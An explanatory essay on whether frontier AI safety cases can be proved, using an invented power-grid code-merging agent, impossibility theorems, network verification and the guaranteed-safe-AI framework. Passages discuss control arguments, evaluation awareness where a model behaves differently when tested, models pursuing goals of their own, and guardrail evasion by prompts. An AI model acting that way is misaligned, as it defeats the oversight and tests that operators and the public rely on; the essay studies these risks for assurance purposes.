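# Can safety cases for frontier AI be proved, and what do evaluations of finished models add?

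## What a safety case is and what proving one could mean

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, together with the software that runs them. Some hope such a case could rest on mathematical proof. Whether that is possible depends on what "proof" means and which parts of the argument it has to cover.

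Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, breaks a case into three elements: a claim that the system has the property the developer wants to assure; evidence, which consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour; and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. For all but the smallest systems, the argument has layers. The top claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, and every branch ends in something measured or observed. The structure is a tree, except that one item of evidence can support two branches.

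*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also requires an objective that sets how safe is safe enough, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the argument holds. It places the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The objective has to concern outcomes. Statements such as "we followed the standard" and "we ran the best tests available" may support a safety claim, but they are not safety claims themselves.

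### From Windscale to frontier AI

The practice grew out of the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), the accident became one of the first case studies from which engineers learned how badly normal operations can go wrong. Britain created a nuclear inspectorate after the fire (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Rushby dates the industry's use of safety cases in design to the same period, and the legal duty to write them to 1965. Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence, and a standard licence condition still requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Safety cases*).

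The early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. The tree structure came later, because of software. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including the emergency shutdown, and the engineers had no good way to fit a computer into a narrative. They decided that a case must contain an explicit argument linking its evidence to its goals. In the 1990s researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard gave these arguments their present form and two graphical notations, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins.

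Other industries adopted the method after disasters. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. This is encouraging, but there is no comparison group. Habli and colleagues looked for firmer evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They found mostly interviews and detailed anecdotes and judged the evidence poor, though they add that hardly any safety method has better evidence.

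In September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people aboard. A recent safety case had pronounced the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the review of the loss, describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) how the manufacturers wrote the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. They left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and did not address the missing fire suppression in the bay where fuel ran close to hot pipes. He called the result "paper safety". He still considered safety cases invaluable, provided they argue that the risks are controlled rather than assume from the start that the system is safe. A more rigorous derivation from the same paperwork would not have corrected the Nimrod case, because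 the paperwork did not match the aircraft, and a proof of a safety case could fail in the same way.

The method reached frontier AI in March 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer estimates the probability of catastrophe over a "deployment window", the period the permission covers, and shows that it is below a threshold, which they illustrate with 0.1%. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues gave a far stricter example, which would rule out even a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No regulator has to accept either figure. Specialists in the older safety-case tradition have mixed views on applying the method to frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that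 frontier cases tend to justify a model after its developer has built it, when a safety case should begin with the design.

### An agent on the power grid

Suppose that a grid operator puts an AI agent to work on its control software, the code that opens and closes breakers and balances supply against demand. Engineers submit changes to this code. The agent reads each change, asks for corrections, and merges what it accepts into the version that runs the grid. The operator wants to claim that the chance of the agent's causing a blackout within a year is below 1 in 10,000. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Three claims hold up the top one:

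- The limits claim: the software around the model restricts what the agent can do. The agent can merge into one code repository only, it can do so only after the automatic tests have passed, and it cannot touch the settings of the protective relays. The evidence would be the code of this gate, its configuration, and the report of a team that tried to get round it.
- The behaviour claim: within those limits the model behaves as intended. It does not let a harmful change through, whether by mistake, because an attacker has tricked it, or in pursuit of some goal of its own. The evidence would come largely from tests of the model.
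- The grid claim: the grid and its operators behave as the rest of the argument assumes. Backup lines carry the load that engineers expect of them, and the control room notices a bad change and reverses it in time. The evidence would be measurements, drills and operating records.

Clymer and colleagues call the limits claim a "control" argument, which shows that a system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it. They call the behaviour claim a "trustworthiness" argument, which shows that a system would not cause the harm even where it could. The grid claim falls under what they call deployment assumptions. They also describe "inability" and "deference" arguments. An inability argument shows that a system could not cause the harm even without restrictions, which is hard to maintain about an agent that can change a grid's software. A deference argument relies on the word of other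 AI systems whose judgement has earned trust.

The limits claim is probably not enough on its own. A gate can check that the tests have passed and that a change doesn't alter the relay settings, but it can't check whether a new rule for cutting off customers in an emergency is sensible, so the operator depends on the model for that.

The arithmetic is simple. Write L, B and G for the limits, behaviour and grid claims, and suppose that when all of them hold throughout the year the agent causes no blackout. A blackout of the agent's making then requires at least one of them to fail, so

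$$P(\text{blackout}) \le P(\text{not } L) + P(\text{not } B) + P(\text{not } G).$$

If each claim has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing, the top claim follows, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose someone proves the limits claim so thoroughly that its chance of failure is effectively zero, but the best available evidence for the behaviour claim leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The sum of the claims' chances of failure is still at least ten times too large. The operator could instead argue in layers, so that a blackout requires both a bad merge and a control room that fails to reverse it, and the two probabilities multiply. But simply multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent, and a change that also corrupts the control room's displays would defeat both layers at once.

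The argument assumes that the three claims together rule out a blackout. Rushby wants steps of this kind, from subclaims to claim, to be strictly deductive, so that all the doubt in a case is confined to its lowest level, where evidence about the world supports the claims. He admits that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible in practice. The difficulty is making sure the subclaims cover every possibility. In his example, engineers argue that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, which works only if the component has no other modes. The grid operator has the same problem. If "behaves as intended" means "merges no harmful change", then an agent that delays an urgent repair can satisfy all three claims and still allow a blackout.

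### Five senses of "provable"

People who say an AI system could be provably safe may mean quite different things. The table ranks these meanings from strongest to weakest by how much achieving each one would establish about actual blackouts.

| Sense of "provable" | What it would mean for the grid agent | What mathematics leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the real world | The agent's work will not black out the actual grid | Whether the premises are true of the actual grid |
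| Proof relative to a world model | In the mathematical description of the grid, the chance of a blackout stays below 1 in 10,000 | Whether the real grid matches the description |
| Proof about one component | The gate never passes a change whose tests have not succeeded | Whether the hardware runs the code as the proof assumes, and whether this was the right rule |
| Statistical bound under stated assumptions | Given so many clean trials, the rate of harmful merges lies below a certain figure with 95% confidence | The trials themselves, and whether they resemble real work |
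| Reasoned judgement | Engineers who know the system examine the case and find it convincing | The weighing of the evidence |

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics that a machine checks, that a system meets its specification in every case the proof covers. The specification is a precise statement of the property to prove. Formal verification is the usual way to prove properties of one component. Researchers who pursue "guaranteed safe AI" want to combine it with a world model to obtain a quantitative guarantee about a system's effects. A world model here is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, not the AI model inside the agent. Every such proof has a trusted base, which is everything it relies on without verification, including the proof checker, the specification, and the assumptions about hardware and surroundings.

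Mathematics alone can provide two of the five, proof relative to a world model and proof about one component, the latter only for the component as the proof describes it. Even if the mathematics were easy, it could not by itself prove a claim about the real world. A deduction guarantees that its conclusion is true of the grid only if its premises are, and someone has to inspect the grid to check the premises. A statistical bound requires observations and an assumption about them, typically that the trials are independent draws from the same mix of changes that the agent will meet in service.

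The remaining sense is judgement, which is more respectable than its place at the bottom suggests. An argument is inductive if its premises strongly support its conclusion without guaranteeing it, and Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of such an argument. Regulators still license nuclear plants on inductive arguments. A realistic case for the grid agent would combine these senses of proof, perhaps with a component proof for the gate, statistics and judgement for the model, and measurement and operating experience for the grid. So a developer who announces a "provable" safety case conveys little unless it is clear which branch the proof covers and what its trusted base includes.

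### Testing the finished model

Developers usually build frontier AI without proving how the model behaves. On this default path, a developer trains a large model, tests the finished model, adds safeguards and deploys it. Testing a model after training is called post-hoc evaluation, as opposed to assurance that engineers build in during design. A post-hoc evaluation is also a retrospective evaluation if the model is already in use or the evaluators work from records of its use. For example, the grid operator might replay 5,000 old changes before launch, some with planted faults, and count how many bad ones the agent accepts. This test is post-hoc but not retrospective. Six months after launch, the operator might run a retrospective evaluation by searching the merge log for changes that engineers later had to undo.

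Either exercise can refute the behaviour claim. If the agent merges even one planted fault that would have tripped a substation, then "the model lets no harmful change through" is false. A clean result would not prove the claim, because the claim covers every change the agent could meet and the replay covers only 5,000 of them.

The operator also can't test everything. Rushby points out that it is impossible to test every path through software of even moderate size. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has about 1.1 trillion paths, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years. A language model is much harder to test exhaustively. If its input is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments such models read) and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

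A developer therefore needs a further premise to draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones, for instance that the tests were a fair sample of real use. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this premise can fail for AI. Some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in any evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. Conditions may also change, for example if users collectively put more effort into defeating a model's safeguards than the evaluators did.

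Their template for an inability argument has six premises, and only one reports a test result: the system failed at "proxy tasks", stand-ins for the dangerous activity, even after training aimed at those tasks. The other five must also hold for that failure to support the argument. The evaluators must have thought of the dangerous strategies, and they must be reasonably competitive with the people and systems that would look for others. Failing the proxy tasks must imply being unable to carry out the strategies. The system must remain incapable for the whole deployment window. Finally, the extra training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. This is the problem of elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability or its real tendencies in a test.

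An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how it behaves. The engineers of the 1950s did not have this difficulty, because a pressure valve behaves the same way during an inspection as at any other time. A model could easily recognise a replay of five-year-old changes as a test, because every file would contain stale dates.

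## Theory: what impossibility theorems rule out

It is impossible to write a program that reads the code of any other program and always reports correctly whether that program could ever do harm. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The grid operator therefore can't rely on such a checker to cover the inputs that tests miss. The theorem leaves open whether a particular AI system can be proved safe, though some writers on AI safety cite it as evidence that none can.

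### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does rather than what its text looks like. For example, whether a program will ever carry out a command to open a circuit breaker is a behavioural property, although anyone can search the program's text for that command.

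The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a contrary program that takes a program's code and predicts whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. The contrary program then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "loops". When the contrary program runs on its own code, the prediction is wrong either way.

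Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never opens the breaker". To find out whether program A stops on input i, they could write a new program that runs A on i, without touching the breaker, and then opens the breaker. The new program opens the breaker exactly when A stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for any other behavioural property, with the roles reversed where necessary.

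### All programs and one program

What people often miss is the order of the quantifiers. The theorem rules out one checker C that is right about every program P:

$$\exists C\;\forall P:\ C(P)\text{ is correct.}$$

Undecidability does not rule out a correct answer for each program separately. For any one program, either a checker that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is right, so the safety of a single program can't be undecidable. The difficulty is finding out which answer is right, and a proof about that program would show this.

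Some programs do resist proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is true. The paper also shows how to defeat any given checker that never wrongly certifies a program. The attacker writes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. The checker can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is harmless but uncertified.

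But an engineer who can't prove one program safe can write another that is easier to prove safe. The gate around the grid agent could have a single merge instruction, placed directly after the check that the tests have passed. The proof that the gate never merges an untested change would then be short. The supplier could also deliver the proof with the program, as in proposals for proof-carrying systems, so that the operator only has to check it.

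Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million randomly generated programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of those whose behaviour he could establish were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of the unsafe ones. Random programs are a poor model of software that an AI system or an attacker writes, so this is only weak evidence about real agents. Still, it suggests that the hard cases are mostly ones that somebody constructs on purpose.

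A large trained model is a particular program, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about it. But nobody designed it to make such proofs possible, and there is no general reason to expect a manageable one.

### Finite models and open-ended agents

Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A language model on its own has a limit. Consider a fixed model with 100,000 possible tokens and a context window (the text it can take into account at once) of one million tokens. The number of full-length inputs is

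$$100{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000} = (10^5)^{10^6} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

Shorter inputs add only about 0.001% to this. Because the list is finite, the model's behaviour is decidable in principle by running the model on every input, with any randomness fixed, and checking every output against the specification. This is infeasible in practice, as it already was for inputs of 1,000 tokens.

The list is too long to enumerate, but a proof could still cover all of it. The proof about the gate covers every change, whatever its length, because the gate's code treats all changes the same way. Proving something about a language model would require finding some comparable regularity in its weights.

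Pérez-Acle proves that even a cleverer general checker can't do without enumeration if it has to be right about every program. Suppose programs run for at most T steps, and a checker always predicts correctly whether a program opens the safe within that time. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker reaches a verdict before time runs out, the verdict is wrong, so a checker that is always right must run for roughly T steps on this program, about as long as the program itself could run. He built such adversaries for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was always right, and every faster one was wrong at every limit. A fast checker therefore has to make mistakes or decline to answer on some programs, though possibly not on the ones that matter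 to the operator.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) gives a related result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a positive answer is undecidable for some idealised classes of encoder, but becomes decidable once the input length is bounded. It is also decidable for one broad class of encoders that use the fixed-precision arithmetic of real computers, but the known upper bound on the running time assumes a machine that can guess, so on an ordinary computer it is more than exponential.

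The grid agent runs in a loop, calls tools, and writes notes to a file that it reads back the next day. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that outside memory can expand what a model can compute. Without it, a deterministic model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory that it could read and write through simple text-matching rules. In each cycle, the software fetched a prompt from memory, passed it to the model, and stored the results, including which prompt to use next. With the model's weights unchanged, this system simulated a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation given enough memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends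 the result to an unaided model that can generate text without limit.

If memory is unlimited, no general method can decide from its starting contents whether such a system will ever stop, or ever open a breaker. Real disks are finite, but one terabyte has about 10 to the power 2.4 trillion possible contents, far too many to check one by one. Checking the model's response to every single prompt would not settle the question either, because a long sequence of individually acceptable steps could still cause harm.

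Even here the theorem concerns all possible starting contents, and particular cases may be easy, as Schuurmans' own result shows. The Turing machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, so the model receives at most 30 different prompts in the simulation. He checked that it answered each one correctly, then used induction to prove how the 540-billion-parameter model behaves over unlimited time. The proof was possible because the surrounding software restricted the model's inputs.

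### How hard is it to verify a network?

For feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a fixed series of layers, the question is decidable but can still take a lot of computation to answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It asks whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. If the output limits describe a dangerous response, the safety property is that no such input exists.

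This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, the check is to run the network once on the alleged bad input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm solves every case of them quickly.

Katz and colleagues prove the hardness by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes

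$$y = 1-\max(0,\ 1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three entries is true and 0 if none is. Another piece computes 1 − x to express "not x". Adding up the outputs for all n clauses gives n exactly when the values solve the puzzle. (A further gadget keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

Worst-case hardness means we should not expect a verifier to be both complete and fast on all networks. A particular network may still be easy to verify, because the networks in the hardness proof were built to encode puzzles. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Treating every ReLU as two separate cases could give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They still proved for 42 of the networks that an intruder directly ahead, under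 stated conditions, never leads to a "clear of conflict" advisory. The proofs took about 11 minutes per network and 52,080 case splits in total. For another property, they succeeded on 41 networks and ran out of time on 4. They acknowledge that rounding errors prevent their results from being a full guarantee.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and experiments will have to show how far verifiers scale. It also matters for a safety case that one bad input is quick to check, while a proof that no bad input exists may be very long. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some safe networks have no short proof of their safety in any proof system.

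### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them (reported in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*). Guardrails are the filters and rules meant to stop an AI system from responding to forbidden requests. If the proof is correct, the limits claim in the grid operator's safety case would be hard to defend wherever it relied on a filter.

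Vassilev circulated the proof in a 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and published an article of the same title in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The preprint's main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length and the computer has no resource limits. The preprint argues that the set of prompts a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks" is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a bad prompt with harmless text. It then introduces a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement it can never accept.

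The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number of bits. The statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many algorithms have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose an algorithm searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Its length is a constant plus roughly log₂ n bits, the space needed to write down n. For large n, this total is less than n, so the algorithm would output a prompt that only algorithms longer than n bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof when n is large.

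This is a standard argument about what checkers can prove, but it doesn't support the preprint's next step, the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest algorithm that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past the guardrails. The policy already blocks the prompts in question, by definition.

The conclusion in the press does not follow from the theorem, and it is false as a statement about every finite set of guardrails. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. It is a single finite rule that blocks infinitely many prompts, and the theorem applies to it in full, yet no prompt gets through. A more useful guardrail would let the grid operator's staff choose from 500 fixed requests and block everything else. The theorem would still apply, but engineers could test the model's response to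 all 500 requests, and an attacker could not get any others through.

Vassilev's second theorem, for real systems with finite context windows, has a further problem. If prompts have a maximum length, the statement is false for every prompt once n is large enough, because a program can always print a prompt by containing a copy of it. The proof treats this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't accept. The argument can be repaired for checkers that are short relative to the prompts, though the repair still wouldn't address evasion. With a finite window, a finite table of every harmful prompt would be a perfect guardrail if someone could define "harmful" exactly and store a table of that size.

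Vassilev's practical advice is sound for other reasons. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The preprint cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. It also gives a better reason for pessimism than the theorem, which is that language is ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, for academic cryptography or for help with a robbery. Such sentences make it hard for a filter to accept every harmless request and refuse every harmful one. Allowing the filter to refuse some harmless requests makes its task easier but makes the system less useful.

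Pérez-Acle states this trade-off precisely for programs. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it can either admit or refuse the cases in between. For example, the eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

### Building from proved parts

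In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that, by Rice's theorem, no method can judge an arbitrary AI system. They argue that developers should therefore start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

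The clearest example from Melo and colleagues is halting. One pass through a neural network always ends, because it consists of finitely many additions, multiplications and activation functions, each of which takes a finite time. An open-ended loop removes this guarantee, so Melo and colleagues restore it by adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

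Halting is an unusually convenient property because finite times add up to a finite time. Safety often doesn't combine so well. Opening either of two power lines may be harmless, while opening both overloads a third. Melo and colleagues don't supply a set of operations that preserves safety in this wider sense. They also grant that halting only makes other properties decidable and doesn't establish them. They suggest 2⁸⁰ possibilities as a tractable number to check, but this would take about 38 years on a million computers, each testing a billion possibilities a second.

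Their other construction is a filter in which a "judge function" examines each input and output of a model that always halts. The system releases the output if the judge function approves it, and otherwise replaces it with a harmless output that the judge function is known to approve. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge function on every input. If the judge function is computable and correct, this is a finite guardrail that no prompt can defeat.

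The result depends almost entirely on that proviso, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty. For "the output is a number between 0 and 1", one of their examples, the judge is trivial. For "this change will not black out the grid", the judge has to predict what breakers, power lines and operators will do after the merge, which requires a description of the grid as well as the text of the change.

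## Theory: guarantees that hold relative to a model of the world

To prove that a merge will not black out the grid, someone has to describe the grid mathematically and then find a proof about it. Both jobs are probably too large for people to do by hand for every change the agent wants to merge. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that AI should do most of this work, including proving that AI is safe.

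### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking a finished one is mechanical. A program confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a few hundred lines of code are enough for such a checker. However intelligent an AI system is, it can't get a false theorem past a correct checker, so people can use its proofs without trusting it or understanding how it works, as long as they understand the specification and the checker.

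Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four jobs: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a task requires, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code meets it. They want people to keep writing the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. AI would do the rest and deliver "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets the specification. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not act on anything that arrived without a valid proof.

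Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs deployed this way would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. They acknowledge that this view is controversial. AI tools would instead turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. An inscrutable system could still be useful if it had to prove that each action it recommended was safe. For instance, the grid agent would submit every merge with a proof that no line will overload.

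They were optimistic about the proving itself because automated provers were improving quickly. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath collection in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

The argument removes the need to trust the prover, which is a real gain, but we must still trust everything else, including the description of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro write that however superintelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible", but this holds only if the premises of the proof are true. If the description of the grid gives a backup line a capacity of 500 megawatts when it can carry only 400, a valid proof can show that an overload is impossible even though one can still occur.

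A powerful prover can make such errors more dangerous. If it tries millions of candidate changes until one passes, it will tend to find changes that pass because of the error. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications have the same problem, because a stand-in for "harm" that works well in normal situations may fail once a capable system optimises against it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find the vulnerabilities. This does not follow from logic alone, since a harmless program may have no proof that it is harmless. Decades of experience with bugs do make the claim plausible for large software systems.

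### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues gathered this proposal and several related ones into a general framework. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

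In the formal version, a policy π chooses the system's next action, possibly at random, from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier V computes this number or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result is acceptable. If ψ is the chance that the grid agent causes a blackout within a year, the operator needs

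$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0,\ 0.0001].$$

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties can't sensibly be given a probability. Nobody knows, for example, the chance that a tired operator will misread a new kind of alarm. The model can instead list the operator's possible reactions, and the verifier then has to establish the guarantee for each of them. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if the model doesn't specify the temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and usually for some things that can't.

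Each component comes in grades, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions implicit in the training data. 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made. 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
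| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties. 4: formal logic with neural components for some human concepts. 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety. 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1–2: improvised or standard tests. 3–5: randomised tests and automated attacks | 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time. 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

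They require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but their definition also allows "asymptotic" guarantees, in which an estimate approaches the right answer as computing time grows without limit. Ammann acknowledges that nobody can rely on such an estimate at any given moment, because the search may have missed something. A system could therefore count as "guaranteed safe" without any firm assurance that it will be safe next year.

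A proof can also reach a high level while establishing only a modest claim. The gate around the grid agent blocks every untested change, whatever the grid does, so a proof of this needs almost no world model and would rate near level 5 for world models. But the rule it proves is limited, at level 3 for specifications, and doesn't cover blackouts.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests inadequate on their own and cite the history of bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models, but bridge engineers used measured loads and steel strengths in their theory, and they learned from the collapses.

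### How much a proof about a model is worth

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most e according to the world model. Call the model and the specification adequate if this bound also holds for real harm on the actual grid. Let d be the chance that they are inadequate, and h the chance of harm if they are. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le (1-d)\,e + d\,h \le e + d\,h.$$

The first term covers the case in which the model and specification are adequate, and the second covers the case in which they aren't. With e at one in a billion, d at 1% and h at 10%,

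$$e + dh = 0.000000001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001000001,$$

or about one in a thousand. If the figures for d and h are right, the risk can't be lower than dh either, because harm in the inadequate case counts in full. A proof a thousand times stronger would reduce the total by about a millionth of its value, while halving d would halve it.

A risk of one in a thousand is ten times what the grid operator can accept. With h at 10%, d has to fall to just under 0.1% to bring the total below 1 in 10,000. To claim a real risk of about two in a billion, an operator would need a d of one in 100 million.

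Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of a similar kind. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, this lower bound is about 99.86% over a day but only about 59% over a year (525,600 steps).

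This is one reason to verify repeatedly for short periods, as the framework allows. Repeating the proof helps only if someone compares the model with the grid between proofs and corrects the model. Otherwise, 365 daily proofs from the same model add up to the same yearly figure.

Mathematics can't supply d, because d concerns the match between a description and something outside it. An engineer could try to prove the description correct from a more detailed one, but would then have to ask whether that one is correct. Even a model built on the laws of physics needs facts that the laws don't contain. Dalrymple and colleagues concede, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like, which someone has to learn by observation.

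For the grid, evidence about d would come from comparing the model's predictions with meter readings, and from how often similar models have turned out to be wrong. Evidence about h would come from drills and past incidents in which a model was wrong and the operators had to cope.

An agent's own behavior can make these estimates out of date. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a delivery robot that trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Existing methods for estimating a model's error often assume that the data keep coming from the same places, or that the agent has already explored everywhere. Delgrange proposes to update the estimate continuously and mark unfamiliar routes as uncertified.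 This is a research agenda, and we don't yet know how well the method works in large, open environments.

Engineers can also reduce h by monitoring the system for observations that contradict the world model and switching to a backup when they find one. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a simple, conservative controller stands by while a capable but untrusted one runs the system. The verifier only has to show that, a few steps ahead, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't show this, the simple controller takes over. The grid operator could do something similar by keeping the previous version of the software ready and verifying that switching back to it would restore supply.

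### The Bayesian harm bound

One way to depend less on a single world model is to use many. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a list of possible models, which they call theories, and weigh each by how well it fits the data. They bound the probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to harm according to the unknown true theory.

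One of the theories is right, but it is not known which. If their estimates of harm are averaged, the wrong theories may outweigh the right one. Always using the highest estimate is safe, but it lets a single implausible theory block everything. The solution is to use the highest estimate from the theories that are still plausible.

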